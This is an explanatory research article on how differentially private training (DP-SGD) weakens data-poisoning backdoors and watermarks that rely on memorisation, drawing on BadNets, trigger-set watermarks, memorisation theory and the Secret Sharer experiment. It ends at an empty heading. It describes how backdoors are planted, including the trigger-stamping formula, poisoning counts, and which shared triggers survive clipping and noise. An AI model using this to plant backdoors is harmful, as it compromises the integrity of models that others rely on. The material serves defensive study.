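# How differential privacy interferes with backdoors that rely on memorisation in neural networks

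## What are differential privacy, memorisation and backdoors?

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding, removing or changing one record in a dataset barely alters the probability of any outcome of a computation on that data. Researchers devised it for statistics on databases of personal records, and later adapted it to training neural networks on sensitive material such as medical files or private messages. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a network acquires in training and shows only on chosen inputs. Attackers plant backdoors to cause errors on demand, and owners plant them to recognise stolen copies of their models. The two subjects come from different fields, privacy and security, but they are connected because neural networks can memorise single training examples. Some backdoors rely on this memorisation, and differentially private training (private training,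 for short) limits it.

### Training by gradients

A neural network that classifies images is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from random parameters and uses a loss function, which gives each training example (an image and its label) a penalty that grows as the network's answer departs from the label. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces the penalty slightly. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, draws a random batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a small step against that average, then repeats the process thousands of times. An example that the network gets badly wrong tends to have a long gradient, and plain averaging does not limit how much that example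 can affect the step.

### The guarantee

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave private training its standard form. In their definition, a randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in a single entry, and for every set S of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta .$$

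For a classifier, the outcome is the trained network, and S can be any set of networks, such as all those that label a certain photograph "cat". The probabilities come from the randomness in training, namely the starting parameters, the choice of batches and the added noise. The guarantee therefore describes the training procedure, and nobody can tell whether it holds by examining one trained network.

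The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget. At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. Suppose δ = 0 and an outcome has a 10% chance when some record is absent. With the record present, the chance must lie between 3.7% and 27.2%, because the inequality applies in both directions. If the chance is 50% without the record, the factor alone sets no useful upper limit, since 2.72 times 50% is more than 100%. But the inequality also covers the opposite outcome, whose chance must be at least 18.4%, so the original outcome's chance can rise to at most 81.6%. At ε = 3, the factor rises to about 20. δ is a small allowance for the plain ε guarantee to fail. Abadi and colleagues recommend a value below one divided by the number of records, or 0.00002 for 50,000 records.

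The guarantee of differential privacy holds even if the other records can't be trusted. Abadi and colleagues explicitly allow for an adversary who controls some or all of them, which is one reason a privacy tool is of interest against poisoned data. However, the guarantee weakens for groups of records, and an attacker rarely inserts just one.

### One step of DP-SGD

The algorithm of Abadi and colleagues, DP-SGD, changes what happens inside each training step:

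1. Put each of the N training examples into the batch independently with probability L/N, so that the batch holds L examples on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each one to length C at most, by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
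5. Divide by L and update the parameters by a step against the result.

Suppose a network has only two parameters and its gradient on some example is (6, 8), a vector of length 10. With a clipping norm of C = 1, the gradient is divided by 10 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1. A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so it is left unchanged. Adding or removing any one example can therefore move the sum of the gradients by at most 1. If the noise multiplier σ is 4, noise with standard deviation 4 is added to each coordinate of the sum, while a single example contributes a vector of length at most 1. Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues (2020), in *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, describe the result as an artificial noise floor, with the unique signal of each example below it.

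DP-SGD clips each example's gradient before averaging. Ordinary training often clips gradients too, for stability, but usually after averaging, which does not limit one example's share of the average. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, warns that some papers report the standard deviation of the noise without dividing it by the clipping norm C, so the same "σ" can mean different amounts of privacy in different papers.

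Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, and an accounting method adds up the total. Abadi and colleagues give an example with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data. Their accounting gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem would have guaranteed only ε ≈ 9.34 for the same run. A published ε is therefore an upper bound, and a better proof can lower it without any change to the training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still builds on essentially the same training step.

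Training with differential privacy lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, Papernot and colleagues reached 66.2% on test images at ε = 7.53, against 76.6% without privacy. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 98.1% at ε = 2.93. Part of the difficulty is choosing the clipping threshold C, since a low value distorts the gradients and a high value adds more noise.

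### What counts as memorisation

In ordinary speech a network "memorises" whatever it fits. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey, complain that much of the literature does the same, using the word for plain learning, and that no single definition has wide acceptance. The most useful one for backdoors comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* For a training algorithm A, a dataset S and its i-th example, with image x and label y,

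$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

An example's memorisation score is the chance that a network predicts the example's given label after training on the full dataset, minus the chance that it does so after training without that example. A typical photograph of a cat scores near 0, because the other cats in the dataset are enough to learn from. A photograph of a cat labelled "truck" can score near 1, because a network would answer "truck" only if it had trained on that photograph. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.5.

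Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated these scores on real data by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of a dataset and comparing the networks that had seen an example with those that had not. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, about 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or higher. These were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and unusual images. The unusual images helped the network learn. Removing the high-scoring examples lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size, which helps to explain why private training is less accurate.

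Like differential privacy, the formula compares a training run with one record and a run without it. "The network gives x the label y" is one of the outcomes that the guarantee covers. Feldman derives an upper limit of e^ε − 1 + δ on the score. At ε = 1 that is about 1.72, which is no restriction because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Applying the definition directly gives a tighter limit. If a network has a 10% chance of giving the label without the example, it has at most a 27% chance with it, a score of 0.17. The highest possible score at ε = 1 is 0.46, reached when the chance rises from about 27% to 73%. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, say that differential privacy provably prevents memorisation of this kind. That is fair for one record and a small ε, but at ε = 3 the same calculation permits a score of 0.91.

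The definition involves removing one example and keeping all the others, so an example with many near-copies in the dataset scores close to 0, even if the copies together taught the network something it would not otherwise have learned.

### Two ways to plant a backdoor

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes three ways to plant a backdoor: poisoning the training data, inserting malicious code into the training software, and editing the finished model's parameters. Private training limits the influence of data, so the first is the relevant one here.

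The best-known attack of this type uses a shared trigger, one pattern that appears in every poisoned example. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, took a random portion of the training images, stamped a small pattern of bright pixels into a corner of each, changed the labels to ones of their choosing and added the results to the training set. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, write the stamping as

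$$T(x)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p ,$$

where the mask m is 1 at the pixels to overwrite and 0 elsewhere, p is the pattern, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The network then trains as usual. In one MNIST experiment Gu and colleagues relabelled each stamped digit as the next digit up. The backdoored network misread 0.48% of normal digits, against 0.50% for a clean network, and gave the attackers' label to more than 99% of stamped ones. In another, a traffic-sign detector learned to take stop signs for speed-limit signs when they bore a sticker (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower). It did so for over 90% of stickered signs, and also for a real stop sign near the researchers' office on which they had put a yellow Post-it note.

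Some later attacks leave the labels of the poisoned images correct, which makes the tampering harder to spot, and some use triggers that differ from image to image (*LoRA as Oracle*, 2026). But Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of experiments on defences still test only against relabelled images, and that more than 73% use MNIST or CIFAR-10.

A trigger set is a fixed list of unusual inputs, each with its own assigned label, rather than a pattern that can be added to new inputs. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) proposed using one as a watermark in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. They collected 100 abstract images, assigned each a random label (one was labelled "automobile") and mixed two of them into every training batch. An owner who suspects theft can later run the same images through the suspect model and count how many of the assigned labels it returns. On CIFAR-10,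 an unmarked network matched 7.0% of the labels, roughly what guessing would give, and a marked one matched all of them. Accuracy on normal test images barely changed, from 93.42% without the watermark to 93.81% with it. Because the labels are random, neither the ordinary photographs nor the other 99 abstract images help the network predict the label of a given abstract image, so it has to learn each one separately.

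### How researchers measure success

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on untouched test images. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the attacker's chosen class:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x))=y_{\text{target}}\big],$$

where f is the trained network, D holds test images from the classes under attack, and the bracket counts 1 when the network gives the target label and 0 otherwise. An attacker wants both numbers high. A defender wants high clean accuracy and a low success rate, though not necessarily zero, because clean networks make mistakes too. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports success rates for networks with entirely clean training labels: 0.1% where the attack would turn trucks into deer, and 6.1% where it would turn dogs into cats. A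 defence that leaves 6% on the second pair has in effect removed the backdoor; the same 6% on the first pair would mean that some of it survives. For a trigger set the corresponding figure is accuracy on the listed items, with a floor near chance.

### The apparent conflict

DP-SGD conflicts with watermarks that rely on a trigger set, because it limits how much any single example can change the network, and each trigger example needs to change it a lot. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) argue that such a watermark depends on overfitting to images unlike the rest of the training data, such as traffic signs in a network trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. These images must produce large gradients to affect the network, but DP-SGD clips large gradients and then adds noise.

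The argument applies less easily to a shared trigger. Every stamped image teaches the network the same association, so removing any one of them changes little, and each could have a memorisation score near 0 even if the network responds to the trigger 99% of the time. This may depend on the number of poisoned examples. Li and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition that needed about 50 poisoned examples among 600,000 images when the trigger was a pattern such as a pair of glasses, and only five when it was a single face. With so few examples, it is much less clear that removing one would change little.

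## Which backdoors depend on memorisation?

A backdoor depends on memorisation if the network has to learn each poisoned example separately. The clearest case is a trigger set with random labels, because learning one item doesn't help the network learn another. A shared trigger seems to be the opposite, because one rule ("this patch means class 0") covers every stamped image. Some researchers describe shared triggers as memorisation too, but they mean something different by the word.

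### From random labels to repeated patterns

If an owner draws each label in a trigger set at random from ten classes, a network not trained on a particular item will return its label one time in ten on average, whatever else it has learned. If a network trained on the item always returns that label, the average memorisation score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Feldman cites an experiment in which every image in ImageNet received a random label from 1,000 classes. A standard network still fitted 91% of the training labels, while its error on test images was 99.9%, the same as guessing.

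The network also has to memorise a single mislabelled example, such as a cat labelled "truck". An image stamped with a red square probably has a score near 0 if 499 others carry the same square and false label. If only one image is stamped, the network could fit its label without using the square at all. The square becomes the easiest thing to learn only when it recurs with the same label on otherwise unrelated images. The number of poisoned examples therefore matters as well as the type of trigger.

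### Do backdoors use spare capacity?

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, make the most formal case that backdoors are a kind of memorisation. They consider classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1. Let H be the set of functions that the classifier could learn, D the distribution of normal inputs, and h\* the function that labels those inputs correctly. The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which there are k non-overlapping sets of inputs, X₁ to X_k, such that for every choice of labels b₁ to b_k some function ĥ in H satisfies

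$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1 .$$

In other words, the classifier can give arbitrary labels to k sets of abnormal inputs and still make no mistakes on normal ones.

A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the image by the sign of the total. Suppose the images have 784 pixels, of which 100 near the border are black (zero) in every normal image. The weights on those 100 pixels have no effect on normal images, so training can set them freely. An attacker can brighten one border pixel in the poisoned images, and a large weight on that pixel will then change the sign of the total. Manoj and Blum prove that if normal data occupy only s of d dimensions, with a clear margin between the classes, the capacity is at least d − s, which is at least 100 here. They also show that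 the capacity is zero for a type of linear classifier whose normal data fill a solid convex region, leaving no unused directions.

Their main theorems apply this idea to sets of stamped inputs. A successful backdoor exists if the capacity for such sets is at least 1, and none exists if it is 0. The number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on the complexity of H and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share of a large dataset can be tiny.

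This does not show that a shared trigger needs memorisation in Feldman's sense. Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful only if it works on new stamped inputs, and their classifier "memorises" one label for a whole set, such as all digits with a bright border pixel, which most people would call learning a rule. They point out that their notion differs from the memorisation of training labels. Their definition also covers a trigger set if each image is treated as a separate set. Both kinds of backdoor therefore need spare capacity, but this requirement does not determine how much the network relies on any one example, which is what differential privacy limits.

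The same ambiguity appears in work on text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, call text backdoors "element-wise memorization", meaning that the network memorises a word, phrase or sentence structure rather than a whole sentence. They measure its strength by the chance that adding the element to a new sentence produces the attacker's label. They prove that an upper bound on the network's error in this task falls as the share of training data containing the trigger rises. Their defence finds frequently repeated elements in the training data, removes those that act as triggers and retrains the network. This cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 8.34 and lowered accuracy by 0.85%. Repetition strengthens memorisation as Wang and colleagues define it but weakens it as Feldman defines it, because removing any one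 sentence then makes less difference to the network.

### Do networks learn triggers as features?

If a shared trigger is a simple rule, networks should learn it quickly. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* with nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10. They trained a network on each poisoned dataset and tracked its average loss on clean and poisoned training images separately. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. For six attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes. Networks also tended to learn the more successful attacks faster. Li and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is a much easier task than ordinary classification because the attacker supplies an explicit link between the trigger and the label.

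However, *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found cases in which the loss on images poisoned by BadNets fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, even though the attack eventually succeeded. It also found that the updates from poisoned examples point in more similar directions, probably because the examples all have the same target class, but at a poisoning rate of 0.1% the combined effect of these updates on the network was weak.

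Fast learning is only indirect evidence, because it concerns images that the network trained on. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, ran a more direct experiment. They put a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, or 500 images, and changed the labels of those images to class 0. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a different random half of the dataset. For a stamped image z, they estimated

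$$g(k)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(z;S')\;\big|\;S'\text{ contains }k\text{ stamped images and } z\notin S'\big],$$

where S′ is the random half used for training and f measures how strongly the trained network favours the attacker's label for z. The condition z ∉ S′ is what makes the experiment informative, because a network cannot have memorised an image that it never saw. As k increased, g rose steadily, while the outputs on clean images did not change. The stamped images therefore helped the network with one another, which random labels cannot do.

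Khaddaj and colleagues define the strength of a feature as g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect on the model's output of adding one more training example that contains it. They propose that a backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in a poisoned dataset. This held for seven of their eight test attacks. In the other, which poisoned 5% of the images, adding more images with the trigger did not change the output, so the measured strength was essentially zero. The trigger became strong again when they trained on 30% of the data instead of 50%. It seems that 50% of the data already included enough images with the trigger for the network to learn it fully.

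But the experiment doesn't show what happens with only five stamped images, because a random half of a dataset with 500 of them will nearly always contain between 200 and 300. Khaddaj and colleagues also didn't compute Feldman's memorisation score for the stamped images. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) computed these scores while studying attacks that insert examples to inflate them, but it didn't test backdoors. Its scores on unattacked data were 0.01 for MNIST and 0.23 for CIFAR-10. Networks therefore memorise very little of MNIST's ordinary data, so a method that blocks memorisation will seem to harm performance less there than on more varied data.

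### Why accurate networks memorise rare examples

Memorisation lets a model fit errors and poison, but Feldman argues that it is also often necessary for accuracy, so blocking it can make the model less accurate. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed from many angles, and most of these subtypes are rare. A dataset will contain exactly one example of some of them. If such a subtype makes up about 1/n of all data, where n is the size of the dataset, memorising its one example will help with similar images later. If the subtype is much rarer than that, memorising the example is almost useless. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise both.

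Feldman makes this precise in a simplified model in which each subtype has a single label. The expected error of any algorithm is at least

$$\text{(lowest achievable error)}+\tau_1\times\text{(expected number of one-off examples it gets wrong)},$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]} .$$

Here α is the frequency of a subtype, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subtype that has appeared exactly once. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subtypes, where the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype, and each of these that the algorithm fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the error. With ten classes, failing to fit these examples adds about 7 percentage points to a minimum error of about 15%.

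Limiting memorisation adds more error when there is less data. In another of Feldman's examples, with ten classes and 5,000 subtypes, capping every memorisation score at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points with 10,000. A privacy budget of ε = ln 6 ≈ 1.8, with δ close to 0, adds the same error in this model. Smaller groups within a dataset therefore lose more accuracy.

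Feldman and Zhang looked for this effect in real images by searching for pairs of a training image and a test image. In each pair, the network had memorised the training image (a score of at least 0.25), and that image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had so large an effect. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72.1% to 45.4%, and overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the overall loss came from the affected images. This is good evidence that some memorised examples are useful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports similar support from language tasks, but states that it is unclear how far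 Feldman's theoretical assumptions apply to typical datasets.

A method that only blocks memorisation cannot distinguish a poisoned example from a rare legitimate one. A correctly labelled photograph of an unusual owl and a mislabelled photograph planted by an attacker may each be the only example of its kind. The network can then fit either label only by memorising it, so the method will tend to stop the network from learning either. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as labels checked by a person.

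Shared triggers raise a similar problem. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can separate triggers from natural features without making assumptions about one or the other. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the network more likely to predict "cat". Tennis balls have a similar effect even with the unaltered dataset, where adding one to a picture can lead a network to predict "tennis ball".

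### The Secret Sharer experiment

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, provided early evidence that private training stops a network from memorising a planted item. They inserted one sentence, "The random number is" followed by nine random digits, into five megabytes of financial news, and trained a small language model to predict the text character by character. They then ranked all the possible numbers by the probability that the model gave them, and defined

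$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of possibilities})-\log_2(\text{rank of the inserted number}).$$

A number in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1. With a billion possibilities, the number ranked first has an exposure of about 30. Carlini and colleagues estimated the values from a fitted curve, so an estimate can slightly exceed 30. For private training they used DP-SGD's clipping and noise with RMSProp, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Selected results were:

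| Training with RMSProp | ε | Test loss (lower is better) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

Extraction recovered the number from the ordinary model but from none of the models trained with differential privacy. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, did not prevent memorisation. Exposure was low even at ε = 1,000,000,000, where the formal guarantee is meaningless, so the guarantee cannot have protected the secret in that run.

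The inserted number closely resembles an item in a trigger set because it is an arbitrary answer to a fixed prompt, and nothing else in the data helps to predict it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about backdoors that use trigger sets, although it used one small model and one inserted sentence. It provides no evidence about backdoors that use a phrase appearing in hundreds of poisoned examples.

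Quick learning alone doesn't prove that a network has found a general rule, because networks can start to memorise an isolated item early in training. When Carlini and colleagues trained a network on a tenth of the text, exposure, their measure of memorisation, had reached 3 after one pass and 8 after three.

### A test with new inputs

A more reliable test is to measure the attack success rate on held-out inputs that carry the trigger and do not belong to the attacker's target class, and to compare it with the rate for a clean network. If the backdoored network's rate is much higher, it has learned a rule about the trigger. The stamped digits of Gu and colleagues pass this test easily. The test cannot be applied to the abstract images of Adi and colleagues, because a new abstract image has no assigned label for the network to infer.

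The new inputs must not be near-copies of training images. Feldman and Zhang found that when one training image had a very large influence on a test image (above 0.4), the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. A near-copy of a memorised image could therefore set off a backdoor even if the network had learned no general rule.

A separate test changes the trigger to measure how broad the rule is. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a language model backdoor triggered by a citation of one section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but their tests of 42 phrases, including other standards, other section numbers and changes of punctuation, pointed to a narrower rule. Image backdoors often tolerate some change to the trigger,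 but *Lilith* (2026) notes that researchers still do not understand well when an unfamiliar trigger will work. A backdoor that responds to only one exact phrase can still be a general rule if that phrase works in new sentences.

Passing the test does not show how many poisoned examples the network needed. The number matters because a rule learned from five examples may depend heavily on each one, which is unlikely with 500. To find the number, a researcher has to retrain the network with fewer and fewer poisoned examples until the success rate on new inputs collapses.

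## How does differentially private training weaken a backdoor?

Clipping and noise can hide what one poisoned example contributes to a training step. They weaken a backdoor less when there are many poisoned examples whose gradients point in similar directions, because their combined contribution can exceed the noise.

### One poisoned example in DP-SGD

If an attacker labels a photograph of a cat "truck", the surprising label produces a long gradient. Papernot and colleagues derive its length for a network's last layer, where the gradient for the assigned class has length (1 − p)‖z‖. Here p is the probability that the network gives to the assigned label, and z is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from the image. If ‖z‖ is 10 for both images, a clean photograph with p = 0.98 has a gradient of length 0.2, and the mislabelled cat with p = 0.01 has one of length 9.9. In ordinary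 training, the mislabelled cat therefore contributes about 50 times as much to the weight update as the clean photograph. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) also measured longer gradients on poisoned images than on clean ones.

If these are the lengths of the whole gradients and the clipping norm C is 1, clipping shortens the cat's gradient to 1 and leaves the clean one at 0.2, so the cat now counts only five times as much. Early in training, when the network is unsure about every image, most clean gradients also exceed the limit, so the cat has no advantage over them.

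With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise along the direction of the cat's gradient is typically about as large as the gradient, so one step leaves little trace of the example. The total noise across all directions is far larger. In a network with a million parameters, its length is about 1,000 per step, while a batch of 500 gradients, each clipped to length 1, can add up to at most 500. Training still works because the noise is spread over a million directions, while the gradients of many clean examples are concentrated in a few shared directions.

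The cat appears in every pass through the data and pushes the model in roughly the same direction each time, while the noise partly cancels itself out. Over enough steps, the accumulated push could therefore exceed the noise. But for a fixed privacy budget, the variance of the noise has to grow in proportion to the number of steps, as Xu and Chen explain in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026). Training for four times as long requires noise with about twice the standard deviation, which cancels the attacker's benefit from the extra steps.

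### A simple model of push against noise

Suppose k poisoned examples have clipped gradients of length C that all point in one fixed direction. Each example enters a batch with probability q, so together they add qkC to the sum of gradients in an average step, and TqkC over T steps. The noise along the same direction has standard deviation σC in each step. Independent random amounts partly cancel, so after T steps the standard deviation is σC√T rather than σCT. The ratio of push to noise is

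$$R=\frac{TqkC}{\sigma C\sqrt{T}}=\frac{kq\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}.$$

The clipping norm cancels out, and so does the learning rate (the size of each training step), because both scale the push and the noise equally. Take 50,000 images, batches of 500, 5,000 steps (50 passes through the data) and σ = 1, so that q = 0.01:

| Poisoned examples | Push, in units of C | Noise, in units of C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
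| 1 | 50 | 71 | 0.7 |
| 100 in the same direction | 5,000 | 71 | 71 |
| 100 in unrelated directions | 50 in each | 71 in each | 0.7 in each |

A trigger set with random labels resembles the last row, because each item needs its own change to the network. A shared trigger resembles the middle row. The model predicts that private training interferes strongly with trigger sets and only weakly with shared triggers that appear in many examples. It also predicts that 100 copies of one trigger-set item would survive as well as a shared trigger. Five aligned examples give a ratio of 3.5, from which it is hard to tell whether the backdoor would survive.

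For one example, the ratio of its push to the noise is q√T/σ, which also largely determines the privacy budget. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) gives a version of the standard privacy theorem that applies when ε is small enough. The theorem requires the noise multiplier σ to be at least a constant times q√(T log(1/δ))/ε, so for a given δ, the ε it guarantees is proportional to q√T/σ. A small privacy budget therefore keeps any single example's push below the noise, however long the training lasts.

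The model illustrates the effect but does not prove it. It assumes that each poisoned gradient keeps a fixed direction, but the direction changes as the network does, so pushes from different steps partly cancel. It also assumes that the gradients always reach the clipping limit, although they shrink once the network starts to give the attacker's label. The model also ignores clean examples, which may push the other way. All of these make the real push weaker than the formula suggests. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the correction of some accumulated noise by later gradients. A ratio well above 1 means that the push stands out from the noise, but the push may still be too small to change a classification.

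### Clipping favours the majority

Clipping can work against poison even without noise, because it changes the solution that training approaches. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, give an example with three data points, −3, −3 and 9. Minimising the average squared distance to them gives their mean, 1. At 1, the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8. With a clipping norm of 1 they become 1, 1 and −1, so the two points at −3 outweigh the third and the estimate moves towards them until it settles at −2.5. Changing the 9 to 900 would move the mean to 298, but the clipped estimate would stay at −2.5.

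For linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to a number, this effect has a familiar form. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) describes clipping as equivalent to replacing the squared loss with the Huber loss. For an error r and a threshold B,

$$\ell_B(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r|\le B,\\ B\left(|r|-\tfrac12 B\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

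With B = 1, an error of 10 adds 9.5 to the loss instead of 50, and making the error larger no longer increases its influence on the solution. Statisticians use this loss to limit the effect of outliers. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) proves more broadly that, for a family of convex models (whose loss has no misleading local minima), clipped training still minimises a well-defined objective, though not the original one.

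The results are weaker for neural networks, whose training losses are not convex. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025) finds that some error from clipping can remain even when the privacy noise is zero, and *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (2025) predicts the same when its method clips each example. The error bound in *Curvature-Aware Clipping* has separate terms for clipping and noise. An effect of clipping alone would help explain why the planted number in *The Secret Sharer* had low exposure even when ε was too large to guarantee anything.

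The bias from clipping need not harm ordinary learning much. Chen and colleagues prove that if the examples' gradients are symmetric around their average, the expected step after clipping is still in a direction that reduces the loss. On two real datasets, they found that the gradients in DP-SGD soon became nearly symmetric. A few large poisoned gradients on one side of the average would break this symmetry, and clipping limits the imbalance they create.

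When poisoned images share a trigger, clipping favours the label that most training images with a given feature have. For the attacker's patch, that is normally the attacker's label, because every training image with the patch has it. For the rest of the image, it is the correct label. A cat with the patch still looks like a cat, and thousands of clean cat images push the network towards labelling it as one.

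### Which patterns survive in theory

Several recent papers analyse private training in small two-layer networks. Each artificial input combines a signal shared by many examples of a class with random noise that differs in every example. The network can fit its training data by learning the signal or by memorising the noise. By analogy, a shared trigger resembles the signal and an item in a trigger set resembles the noise, but none of these papers models a backdoor.

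Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, include both clipping and noise. They measure memorisation by how well the network's weights align with the random part ξ of a training example, and prove that after enough steps, up to constant factors, this alignment is at least

$$\sum_{t}\frac{\eta\Lambda}{n\sqrt{m}}\,(1-p_t)\,\|\xi\|^2\;-\;\eta\,\sigma_n\|A\| .$$

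Here η is the learning rate, n the number of examples, m the width of the network, p_t the probability of the correct label at step t, σ_n the privacy noise and ‖A‖ the typical size of the random parts. Memorisation builds up step by step while p_t is still low. Clipping shrinks each step's contribution through Λ, a factor below 1, and noise counteracts the total. The corresponding term for the shared signal has an extra factor, the number of examples in the class, which plays a similar role to k in the simple model.

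In a simulation with 500 training examples, a model trained without differential privacy learned the signal and the random parts to a similar degree. A model trained privately at ε = 8 still learned the signal, but its alignment with the random parts was far lower and became negative.

Xu and Chen show that the strength of a pattern matters as well as its frequency. In their upper bound on the loss, the part due to privacy noise is proportional to

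$$\frac{m\,\sigma_n}{\Lambda\,\gamma\,\|u\|},$$

where γ is the share of the training data that contains the pattern and ‖u‖ is the pattern's strength. If 100 of 50,000 images contain a trigger, γ is 0.002; for a one-off item it is 0.00002, and this part of the bound is 100 times as large. Xu and Chen also shrank the objects in real images by padding the borders. At ε = 3 and the heaviest padding, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network would probably lose some accuracy too, but the result fits the idea that private training has more trouble with small features. Their theory assumes large batches, which hold a fixed share of the whole dataset, and patterns stronger than the noise. It may not apply well to a faint trigger in 0.2% of the data.

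Noise without clipping has less predictable effects. In *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025) find that private training needs a stronger signal than ordinary training. In their simulations, a signal 0.6 times as strong as the random part was enough at ε = 1 but not at ε = 0.2, where a signal three times as strong as the random part was enough. But they also find that when ordinary training memorises the random parts, private training usually does too, and may memorise them more in some parts of the network. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but Ding and colleagues leave out clipping. Their privacy guarantee holds only with high probability for data from their own simple distribution, and an attacker's example need not come from that distribution.

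*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out clipping but reaches a more favourable result. In its chosen setting, ordinary training memorises the random parts and does poorly on new data, while training with noise learns the signal. The network's units respond very little to weak inputs, and the added noise pushes some of them into a range where the signal can grow. In the noisiest simulation, accuracy on new data was about 95% with added noise and 75% without it. Noise could in principle help a network learn a shared trigger in the same way, though in this setting every example carries the signal.

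All of this work suggests that frequent, strong patterns survive private training best. Researchers disagree about whether noise alone suppresses memorisation, and clipping also seems to be important.

### A prediction that failed

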